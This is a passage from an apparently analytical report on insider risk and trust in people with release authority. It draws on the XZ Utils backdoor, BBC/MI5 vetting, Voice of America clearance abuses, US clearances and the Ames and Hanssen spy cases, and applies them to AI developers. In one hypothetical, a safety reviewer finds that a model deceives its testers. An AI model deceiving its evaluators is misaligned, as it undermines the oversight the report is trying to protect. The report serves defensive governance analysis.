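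Seeking release rights can raise the suspicion. Suppose that 1 in 20 honest long-term contributors seeks them, while every impostor does. Seeking them then has a likelihood ratio of 20. Combined with the 0.9 for good work, this raises the probability that the contributor is an impostor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.8%. The person is still very probably honest, and it would be unfair to treat them as a suspect. But the probability is now about 18 times higher than it was, and the person is about to gain the power to do harm, so this is a sensible time to add a check on the releases themselves.

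### Records that are costly to fake

A good record is stronger evidence of honesty if it is hard for an impostor to produce. With the same prior of 1 in 1,000, a record that impostors produce 10% as often as honest people lowers the probability that someone is an impostor to about 1 in 10,000. If impostors produce it only 1% as often, the probability falls to about 1 in 100,000.

A record of good work is evidence of honesty only if building it burdens an impostor more than an honest person. Two years of patches take a volunteer many evenings, but an intelligence service can get them by paying a salary or two, which is little for access to a large share of the world's servers. Working for years under a traceable legal name is somewhat better evidence, because only the impostor risks prosecution. Giving up power is stronger evidence still, because a contributor who asks for a second signature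 on their own releases, or routes bug reports to people they don't control, makes a later attack harder and loses little if they are honest.

Przymus and Durieux describe how Jia Tan created the project's GitHub repository and, while moving things there, replaced Collin's email address with Jia Tan's as the contact for reporting problems. In January 2024 the project's website also moved to GitHub, where Jia Tan controlled it. Each step also took a chore off an overworked maintainer, so none would have looked suspicious at the time.

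Much of Jia Tan's record also took little effort to build. Jia Tan changed more lines of documentation and translation than of code. Because the translations covered so many languages, Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan used automatic tools or copied from other projects, probably without knowing the languages. They warn that language models could make it even easier to build false credibility, and propose crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person who ran it.

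The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, tried something similar, mainly to inform reviewers, when they asked contributors to label patches written with the help of AI. Only about 10% of the patches in one recent development cycle carried the label, while one senior maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used language models. On 8 October 2026 the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement, according to LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). A long list of competent patches is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it was in 2021, and reviewers often cannot tell how much of the work the contributor did.

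### The case for trust

Collin's decision was nevertheless reasonable. Volunteer projects cannot survive unless their maintainers hand power to people they know mainly through their work. In *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Higgins quotes Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, as saying that all of open source "has been built on trust relationships". XZ had nearly stagnated before Jia Tan arrived. If Collin had refused to share the work, users would have waited longer for repairs, and he would have kept a workload he had openly said was too much for him.

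Most people who spend years on such projects are also what they seem. Cox wrote in 2024 that XZ appeared to be the first known serious supply chain attack on widely used open-source software, meaning an attack that reaches its victims through software they depend on. That is reassuring after decades of open development, although other attacks may have gone undiscovered. Two weeks after Freund's warning, two open-source foundations reported that strangers had made similar attempts to gain control of JavaScript projects, so impostors may be more common than the known successes suggest.

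Closer scrutiny of contributors also has a downside. Jia Tan seemed to gain skills quickly and gave the project an unusual amount of time. These signs look suspicious in retrospect, but Przymus and Durieux point out that enthusiastic, gifted volunteers often show them too. A maintainer who questions everyone who shows these signs will drive away people the project needs.

Identity checks would not necessarily have stopped the attack either. Many people suspect that a state was behind it, though no one has proved this. A state can issue a genuine passport in a false name, or use an employee with a clean history under their real name. An identity check would have made the attack much riskier for a freelance criminal, but a government could have budgeted for it.

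After the attack, a long-standing contributor to XZ and to Gentoo, another version of Linux, became XZ's second main maintainer. The project again relied on a track record, and it is hard to see what else a small volunteer project could have done. But Collin could have got the help he needed without letting one person publish packages that nobody else had compared with the source.

### How Debian admits developers

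Debian, whose development version included the backdoored releases, has a formal procedure for admitting its own developers. Newcomers usually start by preparing software packages that an existing developer, called a sponsor, inspects and uploads for them. To become a full developer, an applicant needs someone in the project to vouch for them and must show reviewers that they understand Debian's principles and can do the technical work. Existing developers also sign the applicant's cryptographic key, traditionally after meeting the applicant and checking their ID. Debian can then link a signed upload to someone other members have met.

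In a mailing-list discussion quoted in Funk's *Re: Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG* (2025), Henrik Ahlgren cited Debian's collection of developer keys as a real use of key signing. But he added that many cryptography experts regard key-signing parties, where people meet to check each other's identity documents, as a kind of role play. A volunteer who glances at a foreign passport is unlikely to recognise a good forgery.

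The procedure would still have made Jia Tan's task harder. Someone would have had to appear in person with documents, before witnesses who could later describe that person. Sponsorship would also have helped, because a second person inspects the newcomer's packages before they go out. That protection ends when a developer becomes a full member and can upload alone. At XZ, Collin alone decided how much power to give Jia Tan, and on what evidence.

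But Debian checks only the people who join Debian. Its developers package software from thousands of outside projects, many of which have no admission procedure. A Debian developer who had passed every check could still import the backdoored XZ release in good faith.

### Reproducible builds

A reproducible build provides a check on the released files that works even if the person making the release is dishonest. A build process turns human-readable source code into files that a computer can run. The build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always produce bit-for-bit identical files. Many ordinary builds fail this test for trivial reasons, such as the software recording when it was built, and developers first have to remove these differences.

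Several people can then build the program independently and calculate a hash of the result, a short string of characters that identifies the file's contents. If the hash of the official release matches theirs, the release came from the source they used. If it differs, someone has to find out why before anyone installs it. To avoid detection, a dishonest releaser would have to tamper with the source itself or get everyone who rebuilds the program to collude.

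Anyone who rebuilt XZ from Jia Tan's release package would have reproduced the backdoor, and the hashes would have matched. Comparing the release package with one generated afresh from the public source code could have exposed the backdoor, because the trigger was missing from that code. The distributor Arch Linux responded on 28 March 2024 by building XZ directly from the public code. Jia Tan's second patch in 2021 had appeared to fix a problem with reproducible builds.

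If Jia Tan had also put the trigger in the public code, all the independent builds would have matched and comparing them would have found nothing. Someone still has to read and understand the source. In late February 2024, Jia Tan added one wrong character to the public code, which disabled a security feature. The code history lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the error. A second approver can easily miss an error that small, much as xAI's reviewers missed a sentence in Grok's prompt.

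An AI developer can easily use part of this method. The team that tests a model can record a hash of its weights, and a system outside the release manager's control can refuse to deploy a file with a different hash. Rebuilding a large model from its training data is far less practical, since training is expensive and rarely produces identical weights twice. Matching hashes would prove that the developer released the model it had tested, but not that the test results justified the release.

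### Changes to maintainer trust in 2025 and 2026

Several open-source projects have made it harder for strangers to contribute, mostly because AI tools have flooded maintainers with poor submissions rather than in response to XZ. In 2026 GitHub began letting projects limit how many open proposals any one outsider can have, and in October it added automatic exemptions for people with old enough accounts or enough accepted changes. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) argues that such limits reduce the volume of submissions but leave the problem of trust unsolved, because attackers often work through accounts that a project already trusts. The exemptions support this argument, since Jia Tan would have met both conditions by the time of the attack.

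Some tools that install software now also offer a cooldown, which makes them wait a set number of days before accepting a new release so that other people have time to discover an attack. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how a contributor to Nx, a set of tools for programmers, installed a malicious package in May 2026 that was 77 minutes old. The project had configured a seven-day cooldown, but its version of the installer was too old to support the setting. A working cooldown would have prevented that installation, but not the XZ attack, which Freund discovered 33 days after the first compromised release. Users of stable Linux versions escaped the XZ attack because their distributors wait much longer than a week before adopting new software.

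The most direct response to XZ has been work on verifying developers' identities. The Linux kernel already requires two existing developers to sign a newcomer's key, but an administrator maintains the collection of keys by hand, and anyone can see who has vouched for whom. In October 2024 Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, called for a replacement that would protect privacy and work for any project. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* reports that the foundation had published a first set of software by 2026. The software lets developers prove that they are real people, and that other real people know them, without entering their identities in a central database. The aim was to have a version ready for the kernel's maintainers to examine at their meeting in Prague in October 2026.

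In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, the outline of a talk planned for the day before that meeting, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) present the system as an answer to attacks like the one on XZ and to the "North Korean developer" problem. They say the latter affects companies as well as open-source projects. Proof of personhood would have made Kumar, Ens and Jansen harder to invent, and without them Collin would have faced less pressure. It would have helped less against Jia Tan, because a real person on a government payroll could have obtained the credential honestly.

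## Loyalty checks on editorial staff at the BBC and Voice of America

From the 1930s the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, secretly passed the names of people it wanted to hire to MI5, the British domestic security service, which advised whether they might misuse the job for political ends. Many of them would never handle an official secret, but the BBC feared what they might do to its programmes. The case therefore bears directly on editorial authority, as does a dispute that began in 2020 at the parent agency of Voice of America, a broadcaster funded by the US government. The agency's chief executive suspended the security clearances of officials who had complained about him.

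### How the BBC's checks worked

*The vetting files* traces the BBC's vetting arrangement with MI5 to 1933, when a BBC executive began meeting the head of MI5 at a flat in Chelsea. Its author, Reynolds, is a former BBC correspondent and was the first journalist to see all the corporation's files on vetting. In 1935 the two organisations agreed that MI5 would check all new staff except "personnel such as charwomen". They feared that engineers might sabotage the network at a critical moment, or that conspirators might discredit the BBC to clear the way for a left-wing government.

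According to Hollingsworth's *MI5 and the BBC*, the checks covered fewer posts in later decades, but still included all news and current affairs journalists, as well as directors, producers and film editors. *Revealed*, the 1985 front-page article by Leigh and Lashmar in The Observer that exposed the system, describes the procedure. An interviewing board first chose its candidate and one or two reserves. The chairman then gave the chosen candidate's name to a BBC liaison officer in Room 105 of Broadcasting House, who sent it to MI5. Staff there ran the name through a computer that held details of 500,000 supposed subversives.

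When MI5 had adverse information about a candidate, it gave the BBC one of three assessments. Category A advised the BBC not to employ the person in any post that gave a direct opportunity to influence broadcasts for a subversive purpose. Category B advised against employing the person unless the BBC had overriding reasons. Category C meant that the information need not rule the person out, but that the BBC might prefer someone else for a post that offered an exceptional opportunity for subversion.

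The BBC formally decided whom to hire. Giles Shaw, a Home Office minister, told Parliament in November 1985 that no outside agency had a veto over BBC appointments (Hansard, 1985). But the BBC's own rule was never to employ anyone in Category A, so MI5 effectively had a veto over those candidates, although a few were hired anyway.

The BBC drew a symbol like a Christmas tree on the personal files of staff who came under suspicion after joining. It also added a note that managers should not promote or transfer them without consulting the director of personnel. When one of these employees went to an industrial tribunal, which could demand the file, the BBC secretly removed the note.

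The BBC did not tell applicants that they were being vetted, only that it had to complete some "formalities", its code word for the process. In 1979 it withdrew a job offer from Yvette Vanson days before she was due to start, wrote that the post should have gone to an internal candidate, and offered her £500 for the inconvenience. *The Blacklist in Room 105* (Leigh and Lashmar, 1985) reports that a senior official later admitted that the explanation was a lie. MI5 had described her as an organiser of the Workers Revolutionary Party, which she had left years earlier.

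### How many people the checks affected

The Washington Times (2006), citing papers that the Sunday Telegraph had obtained, reported that the checks at one stage applied to 6,300 BBC posts, almost a third of the workforce. After talks with the Home Office in the 1960s, the BBC exempted 528 people from the checks, including 81 in make-up and wardrobe and 21 in the library. A review in 1983 exempted about 2,000 more posts and left 3,705 subject to checks.

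In December 1979 Hugh Pierce, a senior appointments official, wrote that the BBC had excluded only 22 of the thousands of people it had vetted over a recent two-year period. The BBC sent 1,287 names to MI5 in 1982. If it sent names at a similar rate in the late 1970s, it excluded fewer than 1 candidate in 100.

Even this low figure is disputed. The Drum's *Secret BBC unit shredded MI5 files on journalists in 1992* (2014) reported that the unit had blacklisted nobody in at least its last 17 years, apparently from about 1975. That contradicts Pierce's count and the case of Tom Archer, a freelance whom the BBC repeatedly turned down for staff jobs from 1979 because a close relative had allegedly joined the Socialist Workers Party.

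### Why the BBC wanted them

The BBC was often keener on vetting than MI5. In the 1960s MI5 wanted to check fewer people, partly because it feared that rejected candidates might sue it for exceeding its remit. Sir Hugh Greene, the BBC's director-general, argued for more checks to keep out subversives. MI5 had wrongly suspected Greene himself of being a communist in 1940.

There were good reasons for some of this vetting. The BBC would have run the country's emergency broadcasts in a nuclear war, and an engineer or announcer working for the enemy could have done enormous harm before anyone could check the output. Some staff also needed classified information for that work. For current affairs staff, the government later gave a different reason, the "overriding requirement" to preserve the impartiality and integrity of BBC news. This concern is real, since a biased editor can mislead millions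 of people without breaking any law, but it is a reason to examine editors' work rather than the associations MI5 examined.

MI5 also insisted on near-total secrecy, even when BBC officials were willing to admit they checked some key staff. For years, this secrecy protected the system from criticism, and the BBC did not have to justify it.

### Opinions, relatives and mistakes

The lists of suspect organisations named communist and Trotskyist groups and, by 1984, the far-right National Front and British National Party. Association counted against an applicant even without membership. The BBC repeatedly refused staff jobs to Stephen Peet, a documentary director with no political activity of his own, because he stayed in touch with a brother who had moved to East Germany. Another director, John Goldschmidt, had spent a few weeks in Czechoslovakia on a student exchange.

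Nobody had to show that these people had slanted a programme or intended to. The BBC also forbade its interviewing boards to ask candidates about politics, so interviewers could not judge whether a candidate's views would affect the work. Michael Rosen told the BBC that he held Marxist views. It hired him as a graduate trainee, then sacked him in 1972, falsely telling him that no department wanted him.

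Candidates did not know about the vetting, so they could not correct errors. Isabel Hilton applied in 1976 to be a reporter at BBC Scotland, and the board there chose her. Leigh and Lashmar reported that MI5 had confused the academic society of which she was secretary with a pro-Chinese group. The government denied this before the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the European Court. The Commission's *Hilton v. the United Kingdom* (1988) sets out the government's account. MI5 raised no objection to Hilton in December 1975. In March 1977 it advised the BBC not to hire her unless there were good reasons to, and in April it withdrew the advice because she had resigned as the society's secretary. By this account, MI5 treated an unpaid university post as a reason not to hire her.

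The Commission declared her complaint inadmissible. It accepted that the BBC had asked for the check only in February 1977, after she had taken another job, so she had not shown that she lost the post because of the check. It did not rule that the procedure was fair, and the government did not dispute that she had no remedy under British law.

In four of the eight cases The Observer described, the BBC lifted the ban after its staff protested, and in Peet's case the ban disappeared after his MP approached a minister. These cases cannot show how often MI5's advice was wrong, because reporters were more likely to hear about people who had influential friends. They do show that an applicant's chance of a hearing depended on knowing someone senior. For example, Hilton happened to know Alastair Hetherington, the head of BBC Scotland.

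Two cases suggest that a security label could also be used to punish awkward journalism. In 1982 a young reporter on a three-month contract used leaks from policemen to report that the authorities had concealed a rape for diplomatic reasons. The local police complained, and within three weeks personnel staff said that the BBC would not renew his contract because he was "subversive". His superiors had the decision reversed. In the other case, the US embassy had earlier complained about Rosen's projects. The timing doesn't prove a motive in either case, but nobody could investigate the motive because the system was secret.

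MI5 also gave the BBC background material on "subversives" in industrial disputes, and BBC executives acknowledged that this material could affect coverage, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). This was a serious problem for a broadcaster that was supposed to report independently on the government. Hilton later described the system as secret police "licensing and blacklisting journalists".

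### Whether the checks prevented harm

No public evidence shows that the routine checks stopped anyone from sabotaging the network or corrupting the news. The checks may have deterred some people, but they could hardly deter applicants, who didn't know about them. Pierce doubted that the 22 people excluded could have done much damage, because colleagues would have noticed and corrected any personal bias. He wanted to keep vetting for the World Service, which broadcast abroad and employed many foreign staff, and for people with access to official secrets.

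The best cases for vetting come from the World Service. Michael Hodder, the last liaison officer, described a member of the Burmese Section who passed dissidents' names to Burma's embassy in London, and a Saudi whose embassy was paying him while he worked for the BBC. Both were serving another party against the duties of their posts. But both already worked for the BBC, and it is unclear whether a routine check had uncovered either of them.

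The checks missed Guy Burgess, a Soviet spy who worked for the BBC during the war and concealed his allegiance. His personal file had no Christmas tree stamp or any other sign that he was a spy, according to *Stuck on the Flypaper* in the London Review of Books. Leigh and Lashmar concluded that even a reformed system would hamper only people who were open about radical opinions. Hodder later shredded the MI5 material that the BBC held on its staff, so historians can no longer compare MI5's suspicions with what those people went on to do.

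The Observer's articles appeared on 18 August 1985. That October the BBC limited vetting to a few people at the top, those who would run emergency broadcasting, and World Service staff thought vulnerable to infiltration. This left 1,400 posts in the domestic services and 793 in the World Service subject to vetting. Some managers fought to keep specialist and foreign correspondents on the list because the BBC's credibility depended on their integrity. The managers succeeded by classing them as having access to restricted government information, although the correspondents had no such access. From 1990 only wartime broadcasting and access to official secrets justified a check. The BBC had stopped trying to certify its editors' loyalty and now used criteria it could apply without asking about anyone's politics.

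### The dispute at Voice of America's parent agency

The US Agency for Global Media (USAGM) oversees Voice of America and several other broadcasters. Its checks on staff were not secret, but it carried them out badly. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the standards for background checks on federal employees. Its *Follow-Up Review of the U.S. Agency for Global Media Suitability Program* (2020) reports that USAGM kept investigating its own staff until 2018, although its authority to do so had expired in December 2012. OPM listed 1,527 invalid investigations. By February 2020, USAGM had arranged new investigations for only 314 people and had made 18 of the 37 corrections OPM required.

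In 2018 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) found that every vetting file it examined at Voice of America's parent agency lacked crucial information, and that investigators had closed some enquiries because of the "passage of time" when less than a month had gone by. The parent agency's financial questionnaire also went far beyond what federal standards allow, asking about spending on makeup and toiletries.

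OPM also disagreed with USAGM about the kind of risk its journalists posed. In 2018 it assessed ten of the agency's posts, including radio broadcasters and an editor of African coverage, and rated all of them at least "high risk public trust". That rating depends on how much damage a person could do to the integrity or efficiency of the service, so it can apply to someone who doesn't handle classified information. USAGM had given most of the posts national-security labels instead, and its staff often chose the label that the hiring manager wanted. As a result, some applicants had to complete a more intrusive questionnaire than their jobs required and then received a less thorough investigation. An AI developer could make the same mistake by ranking jobs by access to model weights and overlooking the person who signs the system card.

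Michael Pack, Donald Trump's choice to lead USAGM, took over in June 2020 and published OPM's review that summer. Agency officials told The Washington Times (2020) that as many as 1,500 current employees, about 40% of the workforce, were not fully vetted, and that this left the country "gravely exposed". The figure was too high. The State Department inspector general's *Review of Allegations Related to the U.S. Agency for Global Media* (2021) reported that about 750 of the people on OPM's list needed a new investigation. The rest had left or held jobs that did not require one. The agency had begun fixing the problems in 2018, before Pack arrived, and an official said that all the new investigations were complete. The inspector general made no recommendations, and the redacted public report mentions no spy or propagandist among the people reinvestigated.

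Pack was right that the vetting was defective, but that is not evidence against the employees who were vetted. USAGM's acting chief executive added that most of its staff were journalists who worked from open sources and had no access to classified information. This addresses the fear of leaks but not OPM's concern about posts of public trust, because a broadcaster can also mislead an audience using open sources.

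### Clearances as a weapon against complaints

Pack then suspended the security clearances of seven of his own executives and put them on leave without a valid reason, according to Government Executive (2023), which summarised the findings of a federal inquiry. He hired a law firm to justify the suspensions only after he had made them. The inquiry treated the suspensions as retaliation for the executives' whistleblower complaints, according to the public radio station WYSU (2023). Michigan Public (2022) reported that the firm received more than $1.6 million without bidding for the work, and that the executives were later exonerated.

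Pack also moved the Voice of America standards editor to another job and left the post empty. The inquiry found that he had violated the firewall, a law that protects the professional independence of the broadcaster's journalists. According to a report by the public broadcaster NPR, quoted in AlterNet's *'Takes one's breath away'*, he discussed with a career employee which senior leaders to force out over their perceived political beliefs. But the inquiry also found that he had the authority to remove the heads of the networks, as OPB's *Federal inquiry details abuses of power by Trump's CEO over Voice of America* (2023) notes.

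Staff and journalists responded with complaints and reporting. In December 2020 the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, ordered the agency to investigate. According to WJCT (2020), this put Pack in charge of starting an inquiry into his own conduct. He resigned in January 2021, and that summer the agency hired three outside experts, who held nearly 80 interviews. According to NPR's *Federal inquiry details abuses of power by Trump's CEO over Voice of America* (2023), their report gave new weight to earlier rulings against him by a federal judge and a District of Columbia judge. The findings cleared the officials' names, but they came out in May 2023, more than two years too late to help the officials do their jobs under Pack.

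### Defining disloyalty and hearing the accused

The BBC made its worst decisions because it treated an opinion, or a relative's opinion, as disloyalty. Under a definition based on duties, a person is disloyal if they have undisclosed obligations to another party, or have already served that party against the duties of the post. That definition would have distinguished Peet from the employee who passed names to the Burmese embassy. An employer can investigate payments, instructions, false statements and undisclosed contacts, but it cannot infer how someone will edit a script from their politics.

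Conviction does sometimes lead to abuse, as may have happened when someone at xAI altered Grok's instructions in May 2025. But the two-person rule protects against partisan edits better than screening for conviction, which will mostly catch people who are honest about their beliefs and teach everyone else to keep quiet.

Whoever gathers the evidence should not make the decision alone. MI5 knew little about editing, and the BBC rarely questioned what MI5 told it. OPM advised USAGM's security office to stop its staff from judging investigations of their own direct reports. The decision-maker also needs written criteria. In 2018, two USAGM adjudicators could not name their criteria without looking at their notes.

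The person under investigation should learn of the check, see at least the substance of any allegation, and be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision. The risk of warning a real spy or exposing a source can justify a short delay or the removal of a name, but hardly permanent silence. Even in the 1980s, the British government acknowledged vetting civil servants and told those who failed. Appeals also have to be quick. BBC Scotland eventually offered Hilton the job, but by then she had gone to London.

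### Safety reviewers who object

At an AI developer, the person most exposed to this kind of misuse is the one who judges safety findings. Suppose a reviewer reports that a new model deceives its testers and recommends against release. A week later the company reopens her background check and suspends her access while it looks into "concerns". The launch goes ahead with a more agreeable reviewer. Even if the company clears her a month later, the suspension will have kept her out of the release decision. This closely resembles the cases of the seven executives and the standards editor, although those involved a government agency, and staff at a private company may have weaker legal protection.

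An objection is also poor evidence of disloyalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 reviewer in 1,000 secretly works for a rival that wants to delay the company's models. Suppose also that honest reviewers object to 10% of releases and the rival's agent objects to 30%. By Bayes' rule, an objection raises the probability that the reviewer is an agent from 0.1% to only about 0.3%. A company that removed everyone who objected to a release would lose about 333 honest reviewers for each agent it caught. It would also keep any disloyal reviewer who wanted a dangerous model released, since that person would have approved it.

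Dissent cannot fully protect a reviewer from investigation, however, or a real agent would only need to file an objection to be safe. If the security team has evidence of secret payments, it should pursue them whatever the reviewer wrote about the model. The company can require written evidence before it suspends anyone, so that it cannot hire lawyers to find reasons later. Someone outside the chain of command for the release should approve the suspension. Anthropic already sends complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member, and a company could send these decisions to one too.

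If the company has to suspend a reviewer who objected to a release, her findings should stay in the file for that release, and a second qualified reviewer, whom the launch team did not choose, should respond to them before the model goes out. An executive would then gain little by questioning the first reviewer's loyalty, because the launch would still have to wait for a response to her findings.

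## US security clearances and the polygraph

The US security clearance system avoids some of the worst faults of the BBC's vetting. Applicants know about the check, officials apply published criteria, and people who fail can usually appeal. Most of the evidence concerns access to classified information, so it is only indirectly relevant to people who decide what an AI developer releases and publishes. The rules for posts whose holders could do harm without seeing any secrets are more directly relevant, as is the requirement that the senior managers of some companies hold clearances themselves.

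### From designation to appeal

The clearance process starts with an assessment of the post. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees clearances, and its *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* require each agency to use a common tool to rate every post for risk and sensitivity. Risk is the public-trust rating that OPM gave to broadcasters' posts at Voice of America's parent agency, while sensitivity concerns damage to national security. An agency can rate a post as sensitive even if its holder never opens a classified document.

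The government is moving to three levels of background investigation. The highest level covers both Top Secret clearances and "high-risk public trust" posts, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An AI developer that followed this rule would investigate the person who approves a release as thoroughly as the engineer who can copy the model weights.

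The candidate then completes Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It covers homes and jobs over the past ten years, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and any part in attempts to overthrow the government by force. A deliberate lie on the form is a crime, so the government can sometimes punish a false answer even when it cannot prove anything worse. The "Private SF-86" in the draft SL5 standard for AI developers is named after this form.

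Investigators check applicants' answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a former intelligence official explains that investigators may interview employers, neighbours, friends and family, and that the CIA also gives its applicants a polygraph test. In early 2025 the fastest 90% of first-time Top Secret cases took 206 days on average, against a goal of 114 days.

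Most people don't wait that long to start work. After some quick record checks, an agency can make a preliminary decision and let the person begin while the investigation continues. About 80% of new workers start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, although only about half of agencies supplied figures. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a new release manager approving models before her background investigation was finished.

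An adjudicator makes the final decision. Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), in force since 2017, sets out thirteen guidelines for national security cases:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behaviour
- personal conduct
- finances
- alcohol
- drugs
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
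- use of information technology

Each guideline describes facts that should worry an adjudicator and facts that can outweigh them. Heavy debt counts against an applicant, for example, but less so if it followed an illness and the applicant is paying it off. The adjudicator weighs everything known about the applicant and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

Several guidelines deal with reliability as much as loyalty, since a heavy drinker may be careless without being disloyal. The guideline on allegiance covers acts such as supporting sabotage or violent overthrow, so an applicant would not fail it for radical opinions alone. But a relative abroad can still count against an applicant under the guideline on foreign influence. Stephen Peet, the BBC director whose brother lived in East Germany, might have had difficulty with that guideline too, but he would at least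 have learned the reason and had a chance to answer it.

After a favourable decision, the agency enrols the person in continuous vetting. Computers search criminal, credit, travel, terrorism and suspicious-transaction records, and send an alert when something new appears. Staff then decide whether to investigate. Previously, the government reinvestigated people only every five or ten years. A private company could copy the questionnaire and the interviews, but without federal help it could not search most of these government records.

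If the decision goes against the applicant, the agency must offer whatever appeal the rules for that type of post provide. A defence contractor's employee, for example, receives written reasons, can reply to them, and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The courts rarely add to these protections. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. An appeal also does little against a quick suspension, as executives under Michael Pack discovered at Voice of America's parent agency.

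### Trusted Workforce 2.0 in 2026

In 2018 the government began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, meant to speed up vetting and replace periodic reinvestigations with continuous checks. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026 reports that DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June, with a few exceptions, and that the FBI became the first agency to investigate people under the new standards. It also reports that a simpler questionnaire, which will replace the SF-86 and two other forms, came into use, though DCSA had collected little more than 300 completed copies.

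By the end of June, 78% of the vetted workforce was in continuous vetting. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late. The government started with the people who handle its most sensitive information, and only 54% of people in public trust posts that do not affect national security were enrolled. They could abuse their positions without having access to secrets, so they resemble an AI developer's release managers more closely than most clearance holders do.

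More alerts also mean more work, and the number waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the same quarter. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have complained about how the government handles alerts, and that DCSA is gathering more information on how it resolves them. While an alert waits, the person it concerns may remain in post. A slow response can be a problem even when officials already know of a concern. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) reports such a finding by the Homeland Security Department's inspector general. The department disputes the finding and says it is wrong to suggest that these employees held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting.

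Auditors have found little evidence about whether the reform makes the workforce more trustworthy. GAO examined 305 statistics that ODNI used to oversee clearances at seven agencies, checking them against the agencies' own case records where it could. It found that 191 (63%) were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 statistics on speed, which ODNI watches most closely, 36 were inaccurate. ODNI officials told GAO that they did not use the data to assess progress towards any goal other than speed. An agency can therefore meet its targets without anyone knowing whether it has become better at recognising disloyal people. In July 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) still listed the unreliable data as a problem ODNI had not addressed.

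Agencies themselves are more positive. When GAO surveyed 45 of them, most reported that continuous vetting had reduced risk, saved money or brought other benefits, according to an article reposted by the National Association of Federal Veterinarians. These are opinions from the organisations that run the checks, but the checks do produce about 1.13 new alerts that need action per 100 people each quarter, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a jobs site for people with clearances. At that rate, a company with 50 people in continuous vetting could expect about two a year. The council counts alerts but does not report how many exposed a spy, and many presumably concern an arrest or a debt.

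Keeping vetting files also creates the risk that they will be stolen. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, says that two breaches in 2015 compromised government records that included vetting files on more than 22 million people. The government has been building a replacement computer system since 2016. It expected to finish in 2019 and now aims for fiscal year 2027. A file listing someone's debts, relatives and past mistakes would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service trying to recruit them. An AI developer that collected such files on its release managers would have to protect them about as well as its model weights.

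### Ames: visible signs and slow enquiries

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in April 1985. He passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while spying, and the FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994. WETA's *DC's Spy Mailboxes* (2024) recounts that the CIA lost nearly all its active agents in the Soviet Union. The Soviet authorities executed some of them.

Unlike Jia Tan, the attacker who spent two years building a good reputation at XZ Utils, Ames had visible faults. The Los Angeles Times' *Who Is Minding the Spyhouse?* (1994) reported that he was often drunk at work and failed to file required reports. He also lived far beyond his salary and paid cash for a $540,000 house. When the CIA asked about his money, he said that his Colombian wife came from a rich family. The agency apparently did not check this story for some time, according to the Los Angeles Times'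 *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*, published the week of his arrest.

According to a Deseret News account of a Washington Post article, a draft of the CIA inspector general's report criticised officials who received information about Ames's spending in 1990 and did not follow it up. It also criticised the polygraph office for passing him despite indications that he had lied on key questions about money. If so, the polygraph may have detected something useful that the examiners dismissed.

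The CIA and FBI began a joint investigation in 1991. Ames topped a list of 29 employees under scrutiny, but the investigators did not ask for financial records for ten months, according to Los Angeles Times (1994). They began the full investigation that caught him only in 1993, when agents searched his rubbish, tapped his phone and followed his car from a light aircraft. The Senate Intelligence Committee, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Ames Case*, blamed a bureaucracy "excessively tolerant of serious personal and professional misconduct".

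Continuous vetting might have helped, since an automated check could have flagged Ames's large cash transactions without being influenced by a personal relationship with him. But the CIA already had a report of his spending. Someone would still have had to doubt his story that the money came from his wife's family and ask for proof.

### Hanssen: a spy who helped with the search

Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow, with long breaks, from 1979 until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) describes him as a senior FBI official with authorised access to counterintelligence data and human intelligence. He had passed the background investigation that the FBI required when he joined in 1976, but the FBI never gave him a polygraph test in the 25 years that followed.

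In 1990 Robert Hanssen's brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, told a supervisor that Hanssen had unexplained cash and might be spying. The supervisor did not pursue it. Three years later Hanssen broke into a colleague's computer, and his superiors believed his claim that he had wanted to show its security was poor. Meanwhile, the investigators looking for the spy spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. They identified Hanssen only after a Russian source sold them material from his KGB file.

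Most of the damage Hanssen did came from his access to secrets, but in one episode he had something closer to editorial authority. According to published accounts, the FBI asked him in the late 1980s to help study possible Soviet spies within the bureau. Hanssen was such a spy, so the assignment gave him a say in what his colleagues would conclude about him. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it let the person who edited a system prompt write the report on how the edit happened.

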